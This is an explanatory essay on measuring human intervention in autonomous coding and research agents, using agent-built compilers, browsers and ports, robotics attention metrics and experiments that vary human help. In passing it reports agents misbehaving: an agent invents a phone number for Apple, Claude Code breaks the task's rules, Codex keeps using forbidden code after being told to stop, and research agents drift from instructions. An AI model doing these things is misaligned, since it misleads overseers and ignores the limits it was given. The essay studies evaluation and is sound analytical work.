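The Bun port began with a complete program to copy. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described an attempt to build new applications without human intervention. A planner agent turns a request into a specification, a generator agent writes the application, and an evaluator agent judges the result.

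The scaffold used a separate evaluator because agents tend to overrate their own work, particularly where quality is a matter of taste. According to InfoQ (2026), Rajasekaran calibrated the evaluator with examples and scoring criteria. For long tasks, the scaffold started fresh agents and gave each one a structured record of the work so far. This worked better than summarising the old context, because models could become cautious as they approached their context limit.

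yx-yan, in *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, summarises the main comparison. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to turn a prompt into a prototype. The three-agent scaffold took six hours and $200, but produced an application that worked. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* identifies the six-hour product as a tool for making retro games, and describes a later four-hour run that produced a music editor for the browser.

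The scaffold ran 18 times as long as the single agent and cost about 22 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using three agents. A single agent with the same budget might have closed some of the gap. The comparison also doesn't show how the scaffold would do on other prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a detailed review of either application.

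Rajasekaran may not have intervened while the agents worked, but he had already given the evaluator his criteria for a good result, so it could send the work back many times without him. These criteria served some of the same purpose as the existing tests for vinext and Bun, though criteria for good design leave more room for judgement than a test with one right answer.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

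In *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI describes a team that made a rule against writing any code itself. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Over five months, a few engineers used OpenAI's Codex to produce about a million lines of code for a product used inside the company.

Throughout the project, the engineers chose what to build, broke goals into smaller pieces, described the tasks and checked the results. When Codex struggled, they looked for what was missing, such as a tool, a rule or documentation, and had Codex add it. For a while, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then wrote down their standards so that agents could do much of the cleaning.

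Lopopolo sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." An application can therefore depend on people every day even if they wrote none of its code. The share of code written by an agent doesn't measure how much people contributed by deciding what the code should do or noticing that it was wrong.

His account doesn't name the product, so outsiders can't assess the code. It is mainly useful as an unusually clear description of the engineers' work, since they had a strict rule about what they couldn't do.

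### Tests, specifications and programs that already existed

Each of the four projects with public code set out to reproduce familiar software. The agents could find the right behaviour by consulting an existing program, its tests or a public standard, and most of that material had taken people years to produce.

The size of this contribution is clearest in vinext. Gergely counts about 67,000 lines of code in vinext and 308,000 lines of tests in the Next.js repository. Faulkner used only some of those tests, but the people who built Next.js had written far more code to check their framework than the agents wrote to reproduce it. Faulkner credits the project's success to good documentation, a comprehensive test suite, the Vite build tool and a capable model. He thinks it wouldn't have worked nearly as well if any one of them had been missing.

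Bun's agents had even more to work from: the original code, which settled most questions about design, and a test suite with about a million assertions (individual checks). The tests were in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been in Zig, someone would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in the translation could have hidden a mistake in the program.

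The compiler project offers the most direct evidence that feedback mattered, because the agents were stuck until Carlini introduced the GCC comparison and made progress afterwards. It wasn't a controlled test, since he may have changed other things at the same time. But his explanation, that the comparison helped by breaking one huge problem into many small ones, is plausible.

FastRender had detailed standards to follow, but it is harder to turn a standard into a program that checks whether every page is rendered correctly. The agents compared screenshots and used the compiler to catch errors. They could also draw on existing designs. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found that the agents' planning documents used Servo and Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, as guides.

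The models had probably learned about these programs in training, as with the benchmarks. Carlini cut off internet access, but that couldn't remove what the models had already learned. Faulkner regards this knowledge as an advantage, and says that Claude could describe parts of Next.js accurately because they appear throughout its training data.

The results are still not trivial. Human engineers porting Bun would also use the tests and documentation, and the work would take them a long time even with that help. A port that relies on existing tests is also exactly what a company wants when it needs to move old software to a new language.

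It is hard to predict from these projects how agents will do on new products, because a company with a new idea has no earlier version to compare the output with. Gergely estimates that AI made vinext at least 100 times faster to build, but cites an average self-reported efficiency gain of only about 10%. The first number is his rough guess and the second relies on people's own reports. Even so, he is probably right that the gap exists partly because tests could easily check vinext.

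Some software owners may keep their tests private. Gergely notes that the developers of SQLite, a widely used database, already sell access to their most comprehensive test suite. If more companies do the same, agents may find it harder to reproduce their software.

### Why experts disagreed about the same code

FastRender impressed some experienced programmers and appalled others. Much of the disagreement came from what they compared it with.

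Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he told Goldman that he might have been wrong by three years. Given that prediction, a browser that displayed real pages in January 2026 was a surprise, even if it was slow and incomplete.

The standard embedding-shapes applied was that an outsider should be able to compile the published code and open a simple page, even if the browser couldn't compete with Chrome. The version Cursor had linked to failed this test. Willison later got the browser to run, which showed that it could work but didn't make the original announcement any easier to check.

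Software Improvement Group, which sells tools for assessing code, compared FastRender with thousands of other systems. It rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5%, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. It estimates that a change at that level takes about four times as long as in a system that scores four. The group didn't test how well the browser displayed pages, so its ratings are compatible with Willison's experience.

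The company also estimated that writing as much Rust by hand would take about 110 person-years. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it rises with the amount of code. If agents write three times as many lines as necessary, the estimate goes up even though the software is harder to maintain.

The swarm looks less remarkable beside a basic browser engine that Willison (2026) described a few days after his interview with Lin. One engineer had built it in three days with a single agent, in 20,000 lines. It may have done much less than FastRender, so its smaller size doesn't show that FastRender's extra code was wasted. But a simple renderer evidently doesn't require thousands of agents, and Software Improvement Group estimates that FastRender's model use likely cost several million dollars.

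Cursor had a different goal from most of its critics. Lin told Willison that the browser was an example to help him study how agents work together, and that he never intended people to use it. For that research, a swarm of agents that works for a week is a success, whatever the browser's quality. polyglotfacto, a forum user who wanted a sound browser engine, thought an expert in web standards should have designed the architecture, and concluded that unsupervised AI couldn't write such an engine.

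Carlini's compiler was a large advance on what Claude Opus 4.5 had produced, which matters to readers who want to know how fast models are improving. It is still a poor substitute for GCC, and someone choosing a compiler will care only about that. Whether FastRender's code compiled when Cursor announced it, by contrast, is a question of fact that Cursor could have settled by publishing a version that outsiders could build.

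### Human roles and independent checks

The table covers only the work that people reported, and they may have done more. None of the six accounts gives a complete list of interventions like the one from the App Store experiment.

| Project | Before the agents started | While they worked | Afterwards | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini wrote the goal, built the scaffold and collected tests | He added tests, automatic checks and the comparison with GCC | He tried to get the remaining limitations fixed, with partial success | Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed |
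| FastRender | Lin designed the scaffold and supplied instructions, standards and reference images | Nobody could steer the agents during a run | Cursor added build instructions | embedding-shapes couldn't compile it; Willison later ran it; Software Improvement Group rated it hard to maintain |
| vinext | Faulkner planned the design with Claude | He set each task, corrected mistakes and made the main decisions | Cloudflare fixed security flaws | Hacktron confirmed 24 findings; Vercel reported seven vulnerabilities |
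| Bun port | Sumner prepared a translation guide and ran a small trial | He monitored the agents and changed their process | The team planned to make the code more like ordinary Rust | Willison found evidence that Claude Code uses it, but didn't review its quality |
| Anthropic's application scaffold | Rajasekaran designed the roles and calibrated the evaluator | The aim was to have no human intervention | Anthropic compared the result with a single agent's | No detailed outside review appears to be public |
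| OpenAI's internal product | The team ruled out hand-written code | Engineers set tasks, checked results and improved the agents' tools and instructions | They regularly cleaned up poor code, later with agents' help | Outsiders can't assess the unnamed product |

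## How to count human interventions

Even if the developers of the large software projects had listed every intervention, a reader would still have to decide how much each one matters.

Kapoor and colleagues want people to step in when an agent meets an incidental obstacle, so that the evaluation measures the most the agent can do (upper-bound elicitation). If a CAPTCHA stops an agent ten minutes into a three-day project and nobody helps, the evaluators learn nothing about how it would have handled the rest of the project.

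The argument against allowing human help is that it makes it harder to tell who achieved the result. In the projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded. Such a success is evidence of what a person and an agent can do together, but how much it reveals about the agent alone depends on the kind of help. If an agent is building a compiler, a person who solves a CAPTCHA for it contributes nothing to the compiler, but a person who points out a bug that has held it up for a day does part of the debugging.

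Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that less human help is the right goal. They argue that researchers have focused too much on what coding agents can do alone, while the people who use them need to explain what they want, steer the work and check it, and that better models won't remove this need. If they are right, a low number of interventions is no advantage to a customer who wanted a say in the work. But they also want researchers to measure how often people have to intervene and how much effort it takes to judge the result, which requires the same records that other researchers need.

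### Four facts about each intervention

The first thing to record is when the help came. Strictly, an intervention happens during a run, but people can give the same help beforehand as an instruction or afterwards as a repair. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) make a similar division in their proposed metrics for robots that assess their own abilities, distinguishing interactions with people before, during and after a task.

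It also matters who started the intervention. A request for help shows that the agent noticed it was stuck. When a person steps in uninvited, nobody can tell whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Sometimes an outside rule requires a person to act, so neither the agent nor the person chose the intervention.

The cause can be a policy, the infrastructure or the agent's own failing, and only the last makes an intervention avoidable.

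Finally, evaluators should record what the person conveyed. These are roughly in order of how much of the thinking the person did:

- *Permission* lets the agent go ahead with something it has already decided to do.
- A *credential*, such as a password, gives the agent access.
- A *hint* points to something the agent could have found or worked out.
- A *correction* identifies a mistake, and perhaps how to fix it.
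- A *new plan* changes how the agent approaches the task.

Examples from the App Store experiment and the large software projects show how different the entries in one list can be:

| What people did | When | Who started it | Why | What they conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the release of the breathing app | During | Apple's rules required it | Policy | Permission |
| Restarted OpenClaw | During | The team, since the agent had stopped | Infrastructure | Nothing about the task |
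| Suggested login details the agent already had | During | The agent | The agent's failing | A hint |
| Corrected parts of vinext that didn't match Next.js | During | Faulkner | The agent's failing | A correction |
| Set up the comparison with GCC | During | Carlini | The agents were stuck | A new plan |
| Redesigned the browser swarm | Before the final run | Lin | Failings in earlier runs | A new plan |
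| Fixed security flaws in vinext | After | Outside researchers | Faults that the agent and Faulkner had missed | A correction |

Evaluators have good reason to treat permissions leniently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes two hypothetical agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that fails unless a user approves a step. A test of unaided performance would rate only the first as dangerous, but if the second needs only one click, the two pose similar risks.

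### Six simple measures

Evaluators can reduce a list of interventions to a single number in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Add up all the interventions | Their causes and how much each one helped |
| Avoidable count | Add up those caused by the agent's failings | Everything the evaluators excused |
| Interventions per hour | Divide the raw count by the length of the run | Whether the agent was working or waiting |
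| Share of steps done by people | Divide human steps by all steps | How hard the steps were |
| Human minutes | Add up the time people spent helping | How much expertise the help required |
| Time between interventions | Average the stretches when the agent ran without help | Whether it made progress in those stretches |

The average time between interventions is essentially the inverse of the hourly rate, so it has the same weakness. The longest stretch without an intervention would give readers information that neither measure does.

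None of these numbers measures quality. An agent could do well on all six by submitting a useless program after ten minutes. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, therefore recommends considering the quality of the result together with the amount of human labour.

### Attention demand

Robotics researchers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to know how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. They needed two quantities. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person spends dealing with the robot. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can then go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Attention demand is

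IE / (IE + NT).

Suppose an engineer spends five minutes instructing a coding agent, which then works usefully for 45 minutes before it needs her again. The agent's attention demand, the share of the time she spends on it, is 5 / (5 + 45), or 10%. In theory she could keep ten such agents busy. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots one person can run fan-out, and calculate it as one divided by the attention demand.

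The ratio includes the time spent writing long instructions, which a count leaves out. If the engineer spends an hour writing a specification and the agent then works alone for three hours, neglect time quadruples, but attention demand rises to 25%. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point with a robot that accepts orders only in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the user is worse off.

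Neglect time is easy to inflate. If a robot drives until it hits an obstacle, slowing it down makes it need attention less often, but it also arrives later. The measure also requires a way to tell whether the robot is still doing useful work. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can pass more tests every hour with a design that can never pass them all.

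The person's trust affects the result too. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often noticed that a robot was heading for trouble and stepped in before the robot detected a problem. A user who doesn't trust the robot steps in sooner. Two engineers could therefore measure different attention demands for the same coding agent if one trusts it less and checks it every ten minutes.

Interaction effort is hard to time because most of it is mental. An engineer looking at an agent's log could be working out what went wrong or thinking about something else. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring it indirectly. One method is to give the person a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measure how much they complete while supervising the robot. Another is to give them more robots than anyone could manage and count how many are doing useful work on average. If the average is five and each robot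 can go without attention for 20 minutes, the interaction effort is 20 / (5 − 1), or five minutes per robot.

### Assisted evaluation

Attention demand measures how much help an agent received, which may be more than it needed. Feng and colleagues propose a way to find the least help an agent needs. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and treat it as separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers made it ask before every action. A raw count of interventions doesn't show whether an agent asked because it needed help or because its developers required it to.

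Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role:

1. As an *operator*, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for particular jobs.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user only clears obstacles the agent can't resolve, supplies missing credentials and signs off important actions.
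5. As an *observer*, the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but not guide it.

In an assisted evaluation, the evaluators first choose a success rate the agent must reach. They then run it on the tasks without help. If it reaches the target, it belongs at level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with a standby user who acts only as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The standby user can be a person or another AI agent and records all the help given. The evaluators use those records to confirm the level.

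An agent's level depends heavily on the target success rate, so a level means little unless the evaluators publish the target with it. For example, an agent might complete six of ten tasks alone, eight with an approver and nine with a consultant. It is a level 5 agent if the target is 60%, level 4 if the target is 80%, and level 3 if the target is 90%.

Chance can also affect the level. Suppose the only task is one the agent completes half the time, whether or not anyone helps. Half of all evaluations would put the agent at level 5, a quarter at level 4 and an eighth at level 3. Repeating each round would reduce this error, but Feng and colleagues already worry about the cost of five rounds, and suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect. Repeating all five rounds ten times would take 50 runs, or about $50,000 at the App Store experiment's price of about $1,000 a run. The method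 therefore suits short, repeatable tasks better than open-world evaluations.

Evaluators can save money by reading the scaffold's code instead of running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) does this, checking features such as whether the design keeps a person in the loop. Feng and colleagues think code inspection is useful as a first check but misses how the agent and user interact. In the App Store experiment, reading the code would have shown that the agent could ask for help, but not that it would lose its login details and need to ask for it.

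### The App Store run under each measure

Kapoor and colleagues list the five interventions in the App Store run, but not how long each one took. The minutes below are therefore assumptions: two each for the login, the two-factor dialog and the release, ten for restarting OpenClaw, and five for the hint about login details. That makes 21 minutes. Someone also checked on the agent every day, which adds 50 minutes at an assumed five minutes a day. The eight hours of preparation is the team's own figure.

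| Measure | Most favourable to the agent | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 5 | 5 |
| Avoidable count | 1 | 2, if the crash of the scaffold counts |
| Interventions per hour | 0.02, over ten days | Up to 4, during the 45 minutes of building and submitting |
| Share of steps done by people | Under 0.2% of all recorded actions | 17%, or one of the six steps in publishing |
| Human minutes (partly assumed) | 21, for the interventions alone | 551, with daily checks and preparation |
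| Average time between interventions | 48 hours | As little as 15 minutes, while building and submitting |
| Attention demand (partly assumed) | 0.15% | 92% |

The hourly rate varies so much because the agent spent nearly all of the ten days waiting for Apple. The hint and the approval of the release came after the agent had submitted the app, so at most three interventions fell within the first 45 minutes. The wait increased the average time between interventions, just as slowing down a robot would. If Apple had approved the app in two days, with the same five interventions, the average would have been about ten hours instead of 48, although the agent would have been no less capable.

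The human share of steps depends on what counts as a step. The agent checked Apple's queue about 2,880 times, so if each check counts, the five human actions are a tiny fraction of the total. But publishing an app has about six main steps, and a person did one of them, the release.

The lowest estimate of attention demand is 21 minutes out of ten days, or 0.15%. The highest leaves out the wait and includes the preparation, which gives 494 minutes of human effort (eight hours, plus 14 minutes for the three interventions that may have come early) and 45 minutes of work by the agent, so the human share is 92%. Both figures are valid, but the 92% is more relevant to someone who wants to publish one app, and the 0.15% to someone who already has the system running.

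Taken literally, 0.15% implies that one person could supervise nearly 700 such agents. Olsen and Goodrich give reasons to doubt such a large number. The more robots a person manages, the longer it takes to choose which one to help and to remember what it was doing.

It is also unclear which of the five levels this run belongs to. No agent could have reached level 5 on this task, because Apple requires a person to approve the release. Most of the help fits the role of an approver. The hint is harder to classify, because Feng and colleagues have approvers supply credentials the user hasn't shared, and this agent already had its login details. An evaluator could count the hint as clearing an obstacle (level 4) or as giving advice (level 3). Nobody repeated the run with less help, so the minimum the agent needed is unknown.

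### Who decides what was avoidable?

The avoidable count can be biased, even though it seems the fairest of these measures because it leaves out interventions that no agent could have prevented. Evaluators usually decide for themselves which interventions were avoidable, and they may want the agent to do well, especially if they work for the company that made it. Kapoor and colleagues were open about their judgement call on the crash, but other evaluators rarely explain such decisions.

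California's rules for testing self-driving cars have had a similar problem. Companies used to report disengagements, or times when the car left autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old rule covered every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. This was close to a raw count, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with the same cars and reckless drivers.

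The department has now dropped the requirement because it found that disengagements provided little insight into safety. Companies instead report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that commenters had asked for this change, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations.

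The new rule is much closer to a count of avoidable interventions, and has the same weakness. If a driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped. Someone has to decide whether the system failed or the driver was just being careful, and the company has an interest in the answer.

For driverless cars that get stuck on the road, the department widened "manual intervention" to include support from a remote driver when the car has no manual controls. Evaluators of coding agents must similarly decide whether to count it as an intervention when someone outside the conversation with the agent changes its tests or restarts its server.

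The comparison with cars is limited because California wanted to measure safety. A routine takeover may reveal little about danger, but it is still relevant to autonomy because a person did that part of the driving. An evaluator who copied California's new rule would discard some evidence of how much the agent did alone.

California also requires companies to report data that are easier to check than their judgement of causes. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists collisions, hard braking and miles travelled among them. For a coding agent, the equivalents are the raw count, the length of the run and the full log. Evaluators could also ask two people who had no part in the experiment to use the log to classify the interventions, and publish any disagreements.

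### One word and a redesign

In a raw count, clicking "Allow" and devising the GCC comparison each count as one intervention, even though devising the comparison required expertise and clicking "Allow" required no knowledge of the task.

A useful way to judge an intervention is to ask whether someone who knew nothing about the project could have given the same help. Such a person could have restarted OpenClaw or approved the release, but couldn't have come up with the GCC comparison. This test is more useful than counting minutes, which is only a little better than counting interventions, because the time a person spends doesn't always match how much guidance the agent gets. Restarting a crashed server might take an hour and give the agent no ideas, while typing "The bug is in the date parser" takes five seconds and could save it two days.

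Broad labels have the same weakness as a raw count. In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues use the label "monitoring" for the human role in both the C compiler project and an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Carlini did monitor his agents, but he also redesigned their feedback, which the label doesn't show.

### Work that moves into preparation

An evaluator can reduce the number of interventions to zero by giving all the help in advance. If an agent loses its login details in a dry run, the evaluator can add their location to the instructions. The agent then finds them in the real run without anyone stepping in, even though its memory has not improved. Tests supplied in advance can have the same effect on a much larger scale, since each failing test gives the agent a correction that someone wrote earlier.

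Olsen and Goodrich observe that engineers may build a robot that runs for a long time unattended, but have to redesign and reprogram it to improve it. They count that work as interaction, and note that it can take far more time than the robot spends working alone. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that even if agents write nearly all the code, human effort will move to specifying what the code should do and evaluating the result.

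Evaluators should report preparation separately from the total and say how much of it someone could reuse. A set-up like the App Store team's can serve for many apps, but instructions that contain the solution to one problem are no use for the next task.

Human work can also move to the end of a run. If nobody looks at the code during the run, someone has to check it all afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the patches agents write for SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human fixes, which makes them harder to check. A run with no interventions and three days of review may take more of a person's time than one with ten short corrections.

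### Requests that agents don't make

A silent guess doesn't add to the number of interventions, as the invented phone number in the App Store run showed. Yet that agent would have lost little by asking. Only the team knew which number Apple should call, so a sensible evaluator would have excused the request and left the avoidable count at one. But the agent had no list of excused requests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that when an agent sometimes asks and sometimes invents an answer, it is hard to predict which it will do in a given case.

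Silent guesses are a familiar problem in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts writing code without asking about what the user left unsaid. The user rejects the result and explains further, and the agent misunderstands something else. One question at the start might have prevented three corrections later. These corrections rightly worsen the agent's intervention count, but if nobody is watching, there are no corrections to count, and the agent gets a perfect score for a program that does the wrong thing.

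Assisted evaluation has this weakness too, because its standby user helps when the agent asks. An agent could guess instead of asking and still reach the target without help if the tests don't check its guesses. Evaluators can reduce the problem by searching the log for facts the agent made up and decisions it wasn't entitled to make, and reporting these alongside the interventions. They can also tell the agent beforehand that it will never be penalized for asking for something only a person could know.

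Rewarding requests could cause the opposite problem. Feng and colleagues worry that people who have stopped paying attention will approve whatever an agent proposes. Those approvals would be recorded as human oversight even though they provide none.

### What evaluators should report

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators allow help with incidental obstacles but record precisely "when, why, and how humans step in". Few evaluators have done so, and nearly every evaluation Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability.

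When, why and how are enough to describe a single intervention. To judge the autonomy of a whole run, a reader also needs to know what happened before and after it, and what the agent did when it should have asked for help. Evaluators should state:

1. *What they were testing.* Readers need to know whether it was the model alone or the model with its scaffold.
2. *The rules for helping.* These include who could step in and on what grounds, and what the evaluators told the agent about asking. They should fix the rules before the run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.
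3. *The preparation.* Evaluators should give the hours spent, the number of dry runs, the instructions and tests they supplied, and how much of this would carry over to another task.
4. *Every intervention, including the excused ones.* Each entry needs the time, who started it, the cause, the exact words or action, the minutes it took and what the agent did next.
5. *Guesses the agent should not have made.* The list should include those that did no harm.
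6. *The work afterwards.* Someone has to check the result and repair it, and that time belongs in the record.
7. *The number of attempts and the quality of the result.* A list of interventions contains neither.

The fourth item takes only a few lines. The entry for the lost login details might read: "After submission, the agent reported it couldn't find the developer account's login details. A team member suggested reusing the details it already had and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory, found an access key instead and went back to checking the queue. Cause: the agent's failing. Time taken: not recorded."

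With the logs and a list like this, a reader who disagrees with the entry for the crash can change it and recount. Most people will see only a headline, but even a headline can include the essentials: "An agent published a simple iPhone app after eight hours of human preparation and two dry runs. People stepped in five times, once because of the agent's mistake, and the agent gave Apple a false phone number."

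## Experiments that vary the amount of human help

A complete list of interventions shows what people did during a run, but not how the agent would have done without them. To learn that, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same long task many times, with and without help. None of the three studies below does quite this. One compares people who have an agent with people who don't, one compares different kinds of guidance, and one withholds help with the research altogether. All three share authors with the CRUX paper on open-world evaluations, so they aren't fully independent of one another.

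### People with and without an agent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized experiment on reproducing published research. In each session, a participant had to run a paper's code and check whether it produced one particular result from the paper. Half of the 20 papers came from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Five of the study's authors each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with an agent, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours each.

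People working by hand could search the web but not use generative AI. In the other sessions, they used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The agent had instructions to work by itself but to stop and ask for help if it was still stuck on the same error after two or three attempts.

Some papers are harder to reproduce than others, and some people work faster. To allow for both, Nadgir and colleagues fitted this model:

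log(duration) = α + β × manual + paper effect + person effect + error

Here, *manual* is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. The estimate of β is 0.7485, which means sessions without the agent took about e^0.7485 ≈ 2.1 times as long. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the agent sessions did.

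The participants knew when they had an agent, and they had co-written the study, so they may have wanted the agent to help. The experiment measured speed, not correctness. At least one attempt matched the published result for 18 of the 20 papers, but that count combines sessions with and without an agent. People who reproduce a result by hand also learn how the code works, and they may not learn this if they delegate the job.

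The control group consisted of people working without agents, so the factor of 2.1 measures how much the agent helped people. It doesn't measure how much people helped the agent, for which a better guide is how often they stepped in. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything after a person had started it. In the other six, the help ranged from a small suggestion to correcting a major error. Nobody repeated those six sessions without help, so the agent might have recovered by itself in some of them.

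Agents also do well on similar tasks when nobody helps. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues' benchmark for reproducing research, the same model in Codex solved 97.4% of 39 tasks. That benchmark is probably easier, because it includes only papers whose code someone has already run successfully.

### Encouragement and direction

In *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, gave two agents a problem that one of his students had failed to solve. The task was to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to act as a simple computer. The network receives the contents of the computer's memory and outputs what they should be after one instruction. Feeding the output back in carries out the next instruction. The computer has only one kind of instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps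 to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction is enough, in principle, to write any program.

Claude Code and Codex received the same prompt. They could train the network or set its weights (internal numbers) by hand, but it had to be an ordinary transformer, with no program code inside it to do the computation. It also had to score 99% on tests that included programs for multiplication and square roots.

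Both agents tried training first and failed. Codex then added ordinary code that decided when to jump and rounded the numbers, and this hybrid passed the tests. Claude Code also used Python arithmetic at first. When Papailiopoulos asked whether part of its design was a real transformer, it replied that it wasn't and rebuilt the network with hand-set weights. That version obeyed the rules and passed, but it didn't show whether anyone could train such a network, which was what Papailiopoulos wanted to know.

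He then guided both agents. Codex got about 26 messages, most of which amounted to telling it to try harder, for example by training for longer. Claude Code got 22 messages. He twice caught it breaking the rules and corrected it. He also suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which reduced the number of symbols the network had to learn from about 65,000 to 256. He thinks this was arguably the main reason the training worked.

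Claude Code's trained network got all of about 3,700 single steps right, and more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of programs it had never seen in full. Codex's best network stayed below 99%, and the network still relied on forbidden code after Codex was told to stop using it.

Papailiopoulos concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement. That conclusion is plausible, but he says he would reject the comparison between the agents if he were reviewing it as a paper. Codex was attempting a harder version of the task, with numbers up to about 8 million, while Claude Code's network handled only −128 to 127. He is fairly confident that Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance, but he didn't test this.

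Claude Code also got fewer messages than Codex, so a raw count would not show the difference in guidance. The share of steps that people performed, which CowPilot (2025) reports for web navigation, would not show it either. That measure works better in a web browser, where most steps are clicks or typed entries of similar size.

### Six days without research help

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the second CRUX experiment, in which they gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't have looked up the findings or learned them in training.

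The "Personas" question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The "TabPFN" question was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Both original papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

On each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. It could also get feedback on its drafts from AI reviewers.

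People stepped in three times, without supplying any research ideas. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite nearly unreadable papers. The bug was an incidental obstacle, but the request for a rewrite was an avoidable intervention because the bad writing was the agents' own failing.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing. But the original authors rejected both papers:

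| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers thought that the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the work then went wrong:

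- *Poor judgement about what makes research publishable.* The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when the results were weak.
- *Uncreative responses to problems.* When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
- *Failure to start again.* The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper about why they didn't work.
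- *Poor awareness of resources.* The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its model budget, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%, though both could check what remained.
- *Instruction drift.* The agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

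To check whether the model or scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution, though it did find a real-world dataset that suited the problem. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. One extra run on one question can't rule out that a better scaffold would help, but it makes it less likely that the problem was specific to OpenClaw.

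The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have biased the scores. Some of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like "adversarial collaborators" to join the core team for future evaluations.

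There is some evidence that the papers were bad regardless of who judged them. The agents had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. But the reviewer might have rejected any paper, since nobody tested it on a good one. METR dealt with a similar problem in its study of maintainers by mixing human patches with the agents' patches, and a future shadow evaluation could mix in human papers in the same way.

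The agents also had much less time than the original authors, who spent months on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped much, because the agents left much of their budgets unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number.

### Which help mattered

The agents needed little help with technical obstacles. In the second CRUX experiment, they got past every one except the OpenClaw bug. In Nadgir and colleagues' agent sessions, participants noted 30 events that blocked progress, and only 10 needed a person. The logs also contained 39 cases where an agent and a person hit the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11, the person recovered better in 6, and the other 22 were ties.

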